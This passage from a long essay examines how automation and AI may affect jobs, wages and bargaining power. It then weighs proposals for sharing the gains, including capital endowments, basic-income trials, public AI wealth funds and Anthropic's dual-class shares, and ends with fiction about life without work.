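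Competition for the remaining jobs makes this worse. People who lose routine, medium-skilled jobs look for less skilled ones. Employers with plenty of applicants then ask for more skills than the work requires, which shuts out the least skilled. People with scarce skills can demand higher pay. Coppola compares the resulting split between "lovely" and "lousy" jobs to an hourglass with a narrowing waist, and thinks the lousy ones are becoming less secure.

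Britain has partly tested the prediction about unemployment. Employment and the minimum wage both kept rising there until the pandemic. For many manual jobs, a machine evidently either did not exist or still cost more than a worker on the minimum wage.

AI may lower the ceiling on pay first for office workers. According to work by the economist Pascual Restrepo, described in Fortune (2026), when AI's abilities advance in sudden leaps, pay drops abruptly for workers whose tasks it learns, while those whose tasks it can't yet do earn large but temporary premiums. There are signs of such premiums in the building of data centres. *The Economist*, which Smith quotes on Noahpinion, reports that hourly earnings rose by more than 13 per cent in electrical-equipment manufacturing in the year to June, and by nearly 8 per cent among electrical contractors. Coppola, by contrast, expected men who thought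 of work as "making stuff" to suffer most.

Coppola did not think an hourglass-shaped job market was inevitable. An office administrator with a computer gets more done and can keep her job, although the economy may need fewer administrators. Bored employees take more sick leave and retire earlier, so automating drudgery should make people more productive. Assistive technology would allow more disabled people to work. At the book's launch, she imagined hairdressers who work out what a client needs and then direct robots to do it. She also expected cheap manufactured goods to leave people more money to spend on personal services and the arts.

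The last of these reasons is incomplete. Cheap goods free up money only for people who have an income, and displaced workers would also compete for jobs in the growing services. Coppola herself says that such competition holds wages down at the bottom of the hourglass. Pay in care or hairdressing would rise only if demand grew faster than the number of people seeking the work, and she doesn't show that it would.

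### Who has power at work

Guy and the economist Peter Skott argue that information technology has shifted bargaining power from most employees to executives since the late 1970s. They call this power-biased technological change. The argument in Guy's essay for Nesta doesn't depend on machines being able to do anyone's job.

Part of the argument concerns monitoring. Employers sometimes pay an efficiency wage, which is more than the going rate, to give employees a reason to work hard and honestly. Suppose a lorry driver values a week of slacking at £10, and the employer has a one-in-ten chance of noticing and sacks anyone it catches. A sacked driver loses the premium, the amount by which the job pays more than the next best one. The expected loss from slacking is therefore a tenth of the premium. To deter slacking, that loss must be at least £10, so the premium must be at least £100 a week.

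In general, if slacking is worth *e* and the employer catches it with probability *q*, the premium must be at least *e*/*q*. A satellite tracker that raises *q* from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the premium from £100 to £20. The driver needs the same skills as before and works at least as hard, but earns £80 a week less. (This counts only one week's lost premium. A driver who expected to stay for years would have more to lose, so a smaller premium would be enough, but the tracker would still cut it by four-fifths.)

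Guy's other example is the shop till. From about 1880, cash registers made it harder to steal money, because the cash had to match the printed receipts. But a cashier could still give a friend a 90 per cent discount by deliberately misplacing the decimal point. Bar codes ended this around 1980. Guy reports that the relative pay of shop staff, lorry drivers and customer service workers fell after employers began to monitor them more closely. He argues that changing skill requirements can't fully explain the fall, since driving a lorry takes the same skills as before.

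That is a good reply to economists who blame a lack of skills, but it doesn't rule out other causes. The United States deregulated its trucking industry in 1980, for example, and competition from new firms weakened the drivers' union. A better test would compare the pay of drivers doing the same work for firms that installed trackers at different times.

Employers can also use the same computers to plan their staff's work. When plans travelled on paper, they were often out of date, so firms relied on clerks and middle managers who knew when to ignore them. It made sense to reward good judgement with pay rises and promotions. Once software can work out the best route or phone script, the employer only has to check that people follow it. Edward Skidelsky's essay calls this "digital Taylorism", after F. W. Taylor, the pioneer of scientific management.

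Executives gained from the same change. They can now merge, split up or outsource parts of a company more easily, so more money depends on their choices. Shareholders will therefore pay them more in the hope of better choices. Guy's examples include the Royal Bank of Scotland's disastrous purchase of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, which shows how much can depend on an executive's decision but hardly shows that higher pay leads to better decisions.

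Workers have also lost chances to halt production. In 1937, workers at one General Motors plant in Michigan brought several large factory complexes to a standstill by sitting down at their stations, which gave their union the power to bargain for higher wages. American long-distance telephone operators could stop the service by standing up together. Today a company can often reroute a call automatically, move production to another factory or hire another supplier. (One sentence in Nesta's text has technology making it "easier" for workers to disrupt production, where Guy's argument needs "harder".)

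This is the least convincing part of his case, because car companies also used computers to keep fewer spare parts in stock, which makes a stoppage spread faster. In 1998, strikes at two General Motors parts plants in Flint, Michigan, shut down nearly all the company's North American assembly plants.

If Guy is right that workers lack power rather than skill, education and training won't solve the problem. This would undercut Westlake and Coppola, who both put a lot of faith in schools. Full employment is no evidence against Guy's view, because lower pay makes people cheaper to hire, so his mechanism could reduce wages while the number of jobs grows.

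### Women's work

Voss asked who held the 47 per cent of US jobs that Frey and Osborne judged to be at high risk of automation. In law firms, for example, the work of paralegals, over 80 per cent of whom were women, was at high risk, but the work of lawyers, over 70 per cent of whom were men, was not. She argued that jobs like the paralegal's have low status because women do them, and that the new jobs managing robots would tend to go to people who already had advantages.

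She also doubted that household robots would free women from housework. Washing machines replaced tubs and washboards, but people then expected cleaner clothes, and women ended up spending more time on housework. Owners of robot vacuum cleaners told researchers that they tidied up before switching the machine on and followed it around in case it got stuck. In one of the fictional scenes in her essay, a cleaner carries two robots up and down a client's stairs and repairs them with copper wire. The work now takes engineering skills, but the pay is still awful, a warning that more skilled work may not be better paid.

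Coppola's account of which jobs are safe is less reliable. She lists education and healthcare among the low-risk fields and describes the safe jobs as mostly male, but most teachers and nurses are women. Many of the jobs that Frey and Osborne rated as high-risk, such as driving and operating machinery, are mostly done by men. She thinks men will have more trouble adapting, because women have already taken the lead in the growing service industries.

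Men and women now use AI at work equally, according to an interview with David Autor quoted in Conversable Economist (2026). But a lawyer and a paralegal can use the same software with very different effects on their pay. Goldman Sachs sees AI holding back employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Women do most customer service work and men hold most technology jobs, so both are losing out. The clearest gains, however, are in building data centres, and construction workers are overwhelmingly men. That fits Voss's expectation that the new jobs would not go to the people who lost the old ones.

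### AI and employment so far

Goldman's economists counted 208,000 layoffs that American companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The count leaves out hiring freezes and jobs left unfilled when people leave. It may also include cuts that companies would have made anyway, since AI is a more flattering reason than weak sales. Goldman's model put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June.

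Monthly figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas are another reason for caution. Lichtenberg reports that employers blamed AI for 38,579 job cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October, though AI had not become less capable in between. Goldman also estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 above its normal trend, but that work ends when the buildings are finished.

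Studies of young workers are more worrying. Brookings, an American think tank, reports that Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records and found that employment fell among the youngest workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, but changed little among older ones. Stanford's Digital Economy Lab estimates that by August 2026, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations was about 19 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been (cited in Faisal, 2026, *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*).

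Other researchers disagree about the cause. Eckhardt and Goldschlag found that unemployment had risen less in the more exposed occupations. But they used a national household survey that is much smaller than the payroll data and classifies unemployed people by their last job, so it can't assign an occupation to graduates who have never had a job. Iscenko and Millet found that job advertisements had fallen more in exposed occupations, but the decline began in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared that November. Something else must have started the decline, though AI may have prolonged it. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, also thinks AI may be partly responsible for a difficult job market in which unemployment among new graduates reached 5.6 per cent in early 2026.

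Smith is more confident that AI isn't destroying jobs overall. In September 2026 he wrote on Noahpinion that the employment rate for Americans of prime working age was close to its record high. He cited a study by Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, who found that companies adopting more AI tend to hire more people, including for entry-level jobs. This is encouraging, but growing companies may be more likely to buy AI, and they may take business from rivals that then cut staff. He also cited Hartley and colleagues, who found that people in jobs more exposed to AI are more afraid of losing them but have not lost them more often.

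The damage may come later, because companies have tended to save automation layoffs for downturns, and Goldman thinks AI could displace one worker in 11 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). But most of this evidence is about the number of jobs, so it tests Coppola's fear of unemployment much better than Smith and Guy's claims about pay.

### What Smith thinks now

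Smith now thinks that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better than them at everything. He argues this in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 Noahpinion post that he republished in 2026. His argument relies on comparative advantage, the principle that people should do what they are best at relative to the other things they could do.

In his example, a unit of computing power can produce $1,000 of value in an hour of working as a doctor, while a human doctor produces only $200. But it could produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer. Using it for the appointment would therefore lose $1,000 of value, so the human sees the patient. In Coppola's terms, the ceiling on the doctor's pay stays high because the computing power produces more value in engineering.

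The argument depends on computing power staying scarce. Suppose there is enough computing power to do all the $2,000 engineering work, and the best remaining use for another unit of it is worth only $500. It then makes sense for AI to see the patient. The human doctor still has a comparative advantage in something, but that work might be worth $50 an hour.

Smith replies that as AI makes society richer, people will find ever more valuable uses for AI, so its time will never become cheap. That may be true, but it is an assumption about what people will want, which comparative advantage doesn't guarantee. He accepts that good wages are possible but not certain. He mainly fears that AI could compete with people for energy and land, as motor vehicles competed with horses for space in cities, and he favours some limits on data centres to prevent this.

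He also still worries that a few owners of AI might become richer than anyone in history while most people keep their jobs and get a small pay rise. Workers' pay would then increase while their share of income fell.

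## How did the authors want to share the gains, and what has been tried?

In rich countries, the gains from industrial machinery eventually reached most people. Steve Randy Waldman argues in Westlake's collection that this was unusual. He thinks early adopters of a technology tend to keep everyone else out, even if they mean no harm.

### Why early adopters exclude others

The first people to use an invention can buy its raw materials cheaply because few others want them yet. Oil, for example, was cheap when few people had engines to burn it. These early adopters grow rich, gain political influence, and build their homes, cities and habits around the low prices. They soon find it very painful to give up this way of life. Most Americans regard indoor plumbing as a necessity, and Waldman thinks a Goldman Sachs banker feels much the same about private schools.

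If everyone else adopted the technology, prices would rise. Waldman estimates that giving the whole world a Western standard of living in the late twentieth century would have taken about four times as much oil and steel as the world produced. High prices encourage people to find new supplies and substitutes, but he thinks this usually takes a few generations. Suppose a household with an income of £50,000 spends £5,000 a year on power for its robots, and universal adoption would quadruple the price. Its bill would rise to £20,000, so it would have a reason to support whatever kept the bill at £5,000, even if it wished no one ill.

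Early adopters therefore use markets and politics to protect their supplies. Outsiders never catch up, and the early adopters blame this on the outsiders' bad institutions or culture. Waldman thinks that this process divided rich countries from poor ones after the Industrial Revolution, and that robots could now divide people within rich countries in the same way. He expects robots to reach Palo Alto before Detroit, and if they need a scarce metal, he expects their owners to want it to stay cheap.

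Waldman recognises that his theory seems to predict more misery than there was, since most people in the West prospered after 1945. He argues that ordinary people then had unusual bargaining power. Factories brought workers together, so they could organise. Large angry crowds could cause too much disruption for governments to ignore. The Second World War weakened old social divisions, and governments had to promise soldiers a share of future wealth. An automated factory has no workforce to go on strike, and governments now have much better technology for controlling people.

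China's industrialisation is harder to explain with Waldman's theory. It pushed up the prices of oil and metals in the 2000s, yet Western companies helped it by building factories there. Waldman suspected that inequality within fast-growing countries made their progress look better than it was, but hundreds of millions of Chinese people escaped extreme poverty, which is hard to reconcile with a strong version of his theory.

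People who own no robots may also have more power than he expected, because the owner of an automated factory still needs permission to build it, even if it has no workers who could strike. In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British MP Liam Byrne (2026) reports that American politicians from the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders to the Republican governor of Texas have called for a halt to new data centres.

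Waldman's emphasis on scarce resources has aged better. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* also identifies land and energy as the likely limits once machines can do all the work, because investment can't create more of them. The essay's guess is that wages have a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years. People could still live well, but only if someone arranged for them to receive dividends, welfare or charity.

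### Kaminska's monopolist

Izabella Kaminska of the *Financial Times* fears that a single company could come to own all the important technology, patents and resources. With no more money to make, it might want worship. It would keep potential rivals ignorant and hide the abundance it had created, "handing out scraps" for everyone else to fight over. Kaminska calls this thought experiment far-fetched.

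A company can profit from rationing something it could supply to everyone, even if it doesn't want worship. Suppose it can serve any number of customers at no extra cost, and 100 people value its service at £1, £2 and so on up to £100. If it charges £50, 51 people buy and it earns £2,550. It can't earn more at any other price, so 49 people go without a service that would cost nothing to give them. A competitor could serve them profitably at a lower price, so Kaminska is right to want governments to stop technological power from concentrating.

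The next part of her essay is also largely speculation, though she presents it as history. She claims that from about 2000 the established rich saw new technology as a threat to their position and moved their money into property and other scarce assets. She argues that free collaborative projects such as Wikipedia then undercut existing businesses, which destroyed jobs, left people unable to pay their mortgages and helped cause the 2008 financial crisis. But American unemployment fell between 2003 and 2006, when lenders were making many of the worst loans, so job losses caused by the internet are a poor explanation for the first wave of defaults.

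AI companies don't yet look like her monopolist either. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic may want the government as a shareholder because they are worried about regulation, Chinese competition and their own profits. A company with no rivals would not need that kind of protection.

### Shares for everyone

Smith thinks ordinary welfare and tax credits would be enough for a while, but relying on them too heavily would cause political trouble. He would rather spread the ownership of capital. He wants governments to make it easier to start a small business, so that more people have what he calls their "own private army of robots". He also wants incentives for large companies to list on the stock market, where ordinary families can buy their shares.

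Smith's most radical proposal is a capital endowment. The government would buy every citizen a diversified portfolio of shares at the age of eighteen, and a temporary ban on selling would stop them from spending it all at once. If machines later reduced the value of a person's work, higher dividends and share prices would make up for some of the loss. Smith compares this to land reform in Latin America, with shares in place of land, and describes it as an extreme measure for an extreme case. Citizens would own assets whose value could rise or fall, whereas a basic income is a regular cash payment, so Westlake's introduction is mistaken when it says that Smith argues for a universal basic income.

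The portfolio would have to be very large to replace a wage. At a return of 5 per cent after inflation, £20,000 of shares yields £1,000 a year, so replacing a £30,000 wage would take £600,000 of shares. About 800,000 people turn eighteen in Britain each year. Giving each of them £20,000 would cost the government £16 billion a year, while giving each £600,000 would cost £480 billion, roughly a third of all public spending.

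The smaller endowment is also weak insurance against a fall in wages. If a worker's £30,000 wage fell by a tenth, the return on the shares would have to rise from £1,000 to £4,000 to make up the loss. The endowment would work better as a pension. If the owner reinvested all the returns until age 65, the £20,000 would grow to about £198,000, enough to yield almost £10,000 a year.

Westlake preferred to start with pensions. If more people had pensions, more people would own shares in the companies that own robots. This is simpler than Smith's plan because pension funds already exist. But low-paid workers can save the least, and a packer who loses her job at forty can't yet draw her pension.

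If the gains from automation were large enough, Westlake also wanted a national endowment to hold wealth on behalf of all citizens. Alaska and Norway both have funds built on oil revenue. Alaska pays residents an annual dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 in recent decades. Westlake mentioned a proposal in Norway to invest in the country's future productivity instead. He didn't think society was ready for a basic income, because so many people judge their own worth and other people's by work.

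He also wanted to tax land, carbon emissions and other things that economists consider better to tax than work. This may be his most useful suggestion, because the savings from automation can be small at first. The hypothetical packing machine, for example, saves only £3,000 a year when it replaces a packer on £18,000. Even if the government gave her the whole saving, she would be £15,000 a year worse off. The saving grows to £13,000 only if the machine's annual cost falls to £5,000. A land tax could raise money until then. If Epoch AI is right that land will remain scarce when machines are plentiful, the tax would also raise more as landowners got richer.

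### Payments for people who might be needed

Waldman would go further and pay a small income to everyone in the world whose government allows it. Rich countries would fund this with taxes, borrowing and newly created money. If the United States sent dollars to Kenyans, for example, the dollars would eventually be spent on American goods, or they would pile up abroad and weaken the dollar, which would make American exports cheaper. Either way, he expects American exporters to hire more people.

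Ten dollars a month for eight billion people would cost $960 billion a year. Waldman thought voters might accept small payments to the very poor more readily than a generous basic income at home, because they resent supporting neighbours who don't work. That now looks too optimistic, because Britain and the United States have both cut foreign aid since 2025. He also acknowledged that exports would stop creating jobs once robots made all the goods, and that rich countries would then need payments or wage subsidies for their own citizens.

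His most original idea is to pay people for their option value, meaning the chance that they will be useful in circumstances nobody can foresee. He borrows the term from finance. The right to buy a share for £100 is useless today if the share costs £80. But if the price has a one-in-ten chance of reaching £150, the right has a one-in-ten chance of being worth £50, so someone might pay about £5 for it now.

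Waldman thinks people could be valuable in the same way. Governments could pay them to keep up blacksmithing and farming without machines, to run old assembly lines, or to attempt inventions that will probably fail. For example, paying 1,000 people with an old skill £20,000 each would cost £20 million a year. If there is a one-in-100 chance each year of an emergency in which they save the country £5 billion, they are worth £50 million a year on average.

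Perks, a police officer interviewed by Tess Reidy, gave an example of why such insurance might be worth having. He said his force had no paper back-up for its computers, so the system "must work or else it all falls apart".

But a country that already has 1,000 blacksmiths gains little from another 100,000. Waldman answers that people's skills should be as varied as possible, but then somebody has to decide which unlikely skills deserve a salary. His argument also assumes that machines won't be better than people in emergencies too. Option value is a good reason to support some people whom the market would not pay, but it probably can't justify supporting everyone.

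### What governments and charities have tried

Britain had already tried something like Smith's endowment. The Labour government's Child Trust Funds gave £250, or £500 in poorer families, to children born from September 2002, who couldn't touch the money until they were eighteen. The next government cut the payments in 2010 and closed the scheme to children born after 2 January 2011. In 2024 the tax authority reported that about 670,000 young adults had not claimed their accounts, which held about £2,200 on average, enough to yield £110 a year at 5 per cent.

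The United States began a similar scheme under a 2025 law, which invests $1,000 in American shares for each citizen born from 2025 to 2028. At 5 per cent a year, the money would grow to about $2,400 by age eighteen. Families can add up to $5,000 a year, and a child whose parents always add the maximum would have about $140,000. Smith's insurance needs a large payment from the government, whereas a tax-favoured account mainly helps people who already have money to save.

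The evidence on regular cash payments is better. The charity GiveDirectly runs the largest basic-income trial, in Kenya, where researchers randomly assigned 295 villages to four groups. In 44 villages every adult receives about 75 cents a day for twelve years, in 80 they received it for two years, and in 71 they received about $500 at once. The other 100 villages received nothing. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues reported in 2023 that, after about two years, recipients were not working less overall, although many had moved from paid jobs into their own businesses. These results support Waldman's case for sending money to poor countries and suggest that cash may also produce the small businesses Smith wanted.

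A research group backed by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years. A comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024 that the $1,000 group worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group and earned about $1,500 a year less, excluding the payments. The $1,000 group's stress fell and their mental health improved in the first year, but these effects faded.

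The drop of 1.3 hours was small, but recipients knew that the money would stop after three years, and they could still get jobs. Neither trial shows what a permanent payment would do in a rich country where machines did most of the work, or how people would react to the taxes that paid for it.

Politics has held back basic income in the United States as well. Erika D. Smith's *Elon Musk Has a Point on the AI Economy* (2026) reports that an earlier pilot in a Californian city gave more than 100 residents unconditional cash for two years, and that cities in 35 states copied it. Republicans then tried to ban such programmes, and Smith describes the movement as "on life support".

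### Public funds for AI shares

Altman has since moved from basic income towards "collective ownership" of parts of AI, according to Slashdot's *Tech CEOs Call for a Universal Basic Income*. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, much like Westlake's national endowment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested either a basic income funded by taxes on relevant companies or capital gains, or "universal capital accounts", which sound closer to Smith's plan. In Britain, Byrne has called for a National AI Dividend Fund.

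The most detailed proposal is a bill from Sanders, described in Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). AI companies with annual sales above $200 million would pay a one-time tax in shares to a sovereign wealth fund, giving the public half of each company. The fund could never sell the shares, but each year it could pay out 5 per cent of their average market value, as cash to citizens and as spending on housing, education and health care.

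In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, the blogger Cameron (2026) reports that Sanders's office values the fund at $7 trillion. Five per cent of that is $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for each of about 340 million Americans, which matches Sanders's estimate of the first annual payment. But paying everyone $1,000 would use nearly all of the $350 billion and leave little for housing or schools. The annual payment would also be only a twelfth of what people in Altman's trial received.

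Sanders expects the money to come from dividends, but he has acknowledged that many AI companies don't make a profit. If the fund owned half the shares and every share paid the same dividend, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to get its $350 billion.

Cameron argues that AI companies are too different from the industries behind the Norwegian and Alaskan funds. Those governments already had a claim to the oil, whereas Sanders would take shares from private owners. Norway also spreads its fund across thousands of companies, while Sanders's fund would depend on one industry.

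That concentration would be a serious flaw in a pension fund, but it makes some sense as insurance against losing work to AI. If AI fails, the shares lose value but people keep their jobs. If AI replaces workers and makes its owners rich, the fund pays out when people need it most. The insurance fails if AI replaces workers but competition keeps the AI companies' profits low, because the gains would go to their customers. A fund that held shares in many industries would cover that case better.

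*69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a survey in which 69 per cent supported making AI companies hand half their stock to a public fund. Roll Call described Sanders's bill as unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress, but President Trump has also talked about giving the public a stake.

### Shares without control

Anthropic's plans for its stock-market listing, which it filed in October 2026, show that widespread ownership need not give the public control. The public can buy only Class A shares, which have one vote each but together can never carry more than 49.9 per cent of the total. A single Class F share carries the other 50.1 per cent on almost everything, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The Class F share belongs to a company owned by Anthropic's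 seven founders and gives them no right to profits. Another single share lets a trust elect most of the board.

The figures in Lichtenberg's article imply that the founders own about a tenth of Anthropic between them. They have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, which would leave them with about 2 per cent of the company and the same 50.1 per cent of the vote. Even if a citizens' fund bought every Class A share, the founders could outvote it. (If most of the founders can't agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the public's.)

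Smith wanted large companies to list so that ordinary families could share in their profits, and shareholder voting rights hardly matter for that purpose. Since 1980, technology companies that listed with more than one class of share have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, according to figures Lichtenberg cites. The timing of the listing matters more. The Chinese business news group 第一财经 reported in *效仿马斯克？* (2026) that Anthropic was already worth nearly $2 trillion in August. Most of its growth to date had therefore gone to people and companies that invested before the public could.

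Kaminska worries about power, which dividends do nothing to address. Sanders shares this concern, and wants the public to have voting shares so that it can stop AI developments that would destroy jobs. To give the public that power at Anthropic, his bill would have to override the founders' share and the trust as well as transfer stock. A seven-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would control the public's votes in every large AI company. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics of government stakes overlook their civic benefits. But a president who filled the board with loyalists would have great power over the whole industry, which is close to what Kaminska feared from a company.

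### What people would do all day

Money might not be enough to make life without jobs worth living. The science writer Jon Turney looks at how novelists have imagined such a life and finds that science fiction rarely deals with work convincingly. Many stories give a robot one job, such as butler, and leave the rest of society unchanged.

Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano* (1952) is an exception. Machines have taken over the factories, and only a small group of managers and engineers still have proper jobs. Everyone else must join the army or do make-work for the Reconstruction and Reclamation Corps. They are paid but find their lives unrewarding. Some rebel against the machines to restore the dignity of labour, but they fail.

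Waldman's blacksmiths could end up feeling much the same. They would at least have a real reason to practise, because someone might need their skills one day. But they could work for decades without being needed, and it may be hard to take pride in work done only as a precaution.

Nancy Kress suggests in a 2006 story that people would react differently to machines that can make almost anything. When the machines arrive in a small town, most people stop going to work, including teachers and police officers, and normal life falls apart. The narrator ends up on a farm with scientists, actors, a furniture maker and others who still want to work. She concludes that the machines have sorted people by whether they like working, rather than by money and education as the old economy did.

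Turney finds his one real utopia in Iain Banks's novels about the Culture, a galaxy-wide civilisation. Machines make everything there, and human work is indistinguishable from play. Some people help supervise factories because they enjoy it, and the Culture adjusts the amount of supervision to match the number of volunteers. Banks explained that people hate to feel exploited, "but they also hate to feel useless".

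Altman has offered a similar hope, writing that the jobs of the distant future may look "very fake" to us but feel important to the people doing them. The literary scholar Ted Underwood, who quotes him, finds this prospect unappealing and isn't surprised that it leaves people bored and depressed. The Culture's factory supervisors have the same problem if they want to be needed, since the machines could manage without them, but not if they simply enjoy the work, as people enjoy chess or gardening today. Vonnegut's workers have never had the chance to learn what they would enjoy, because their society still expects them to earn a living.
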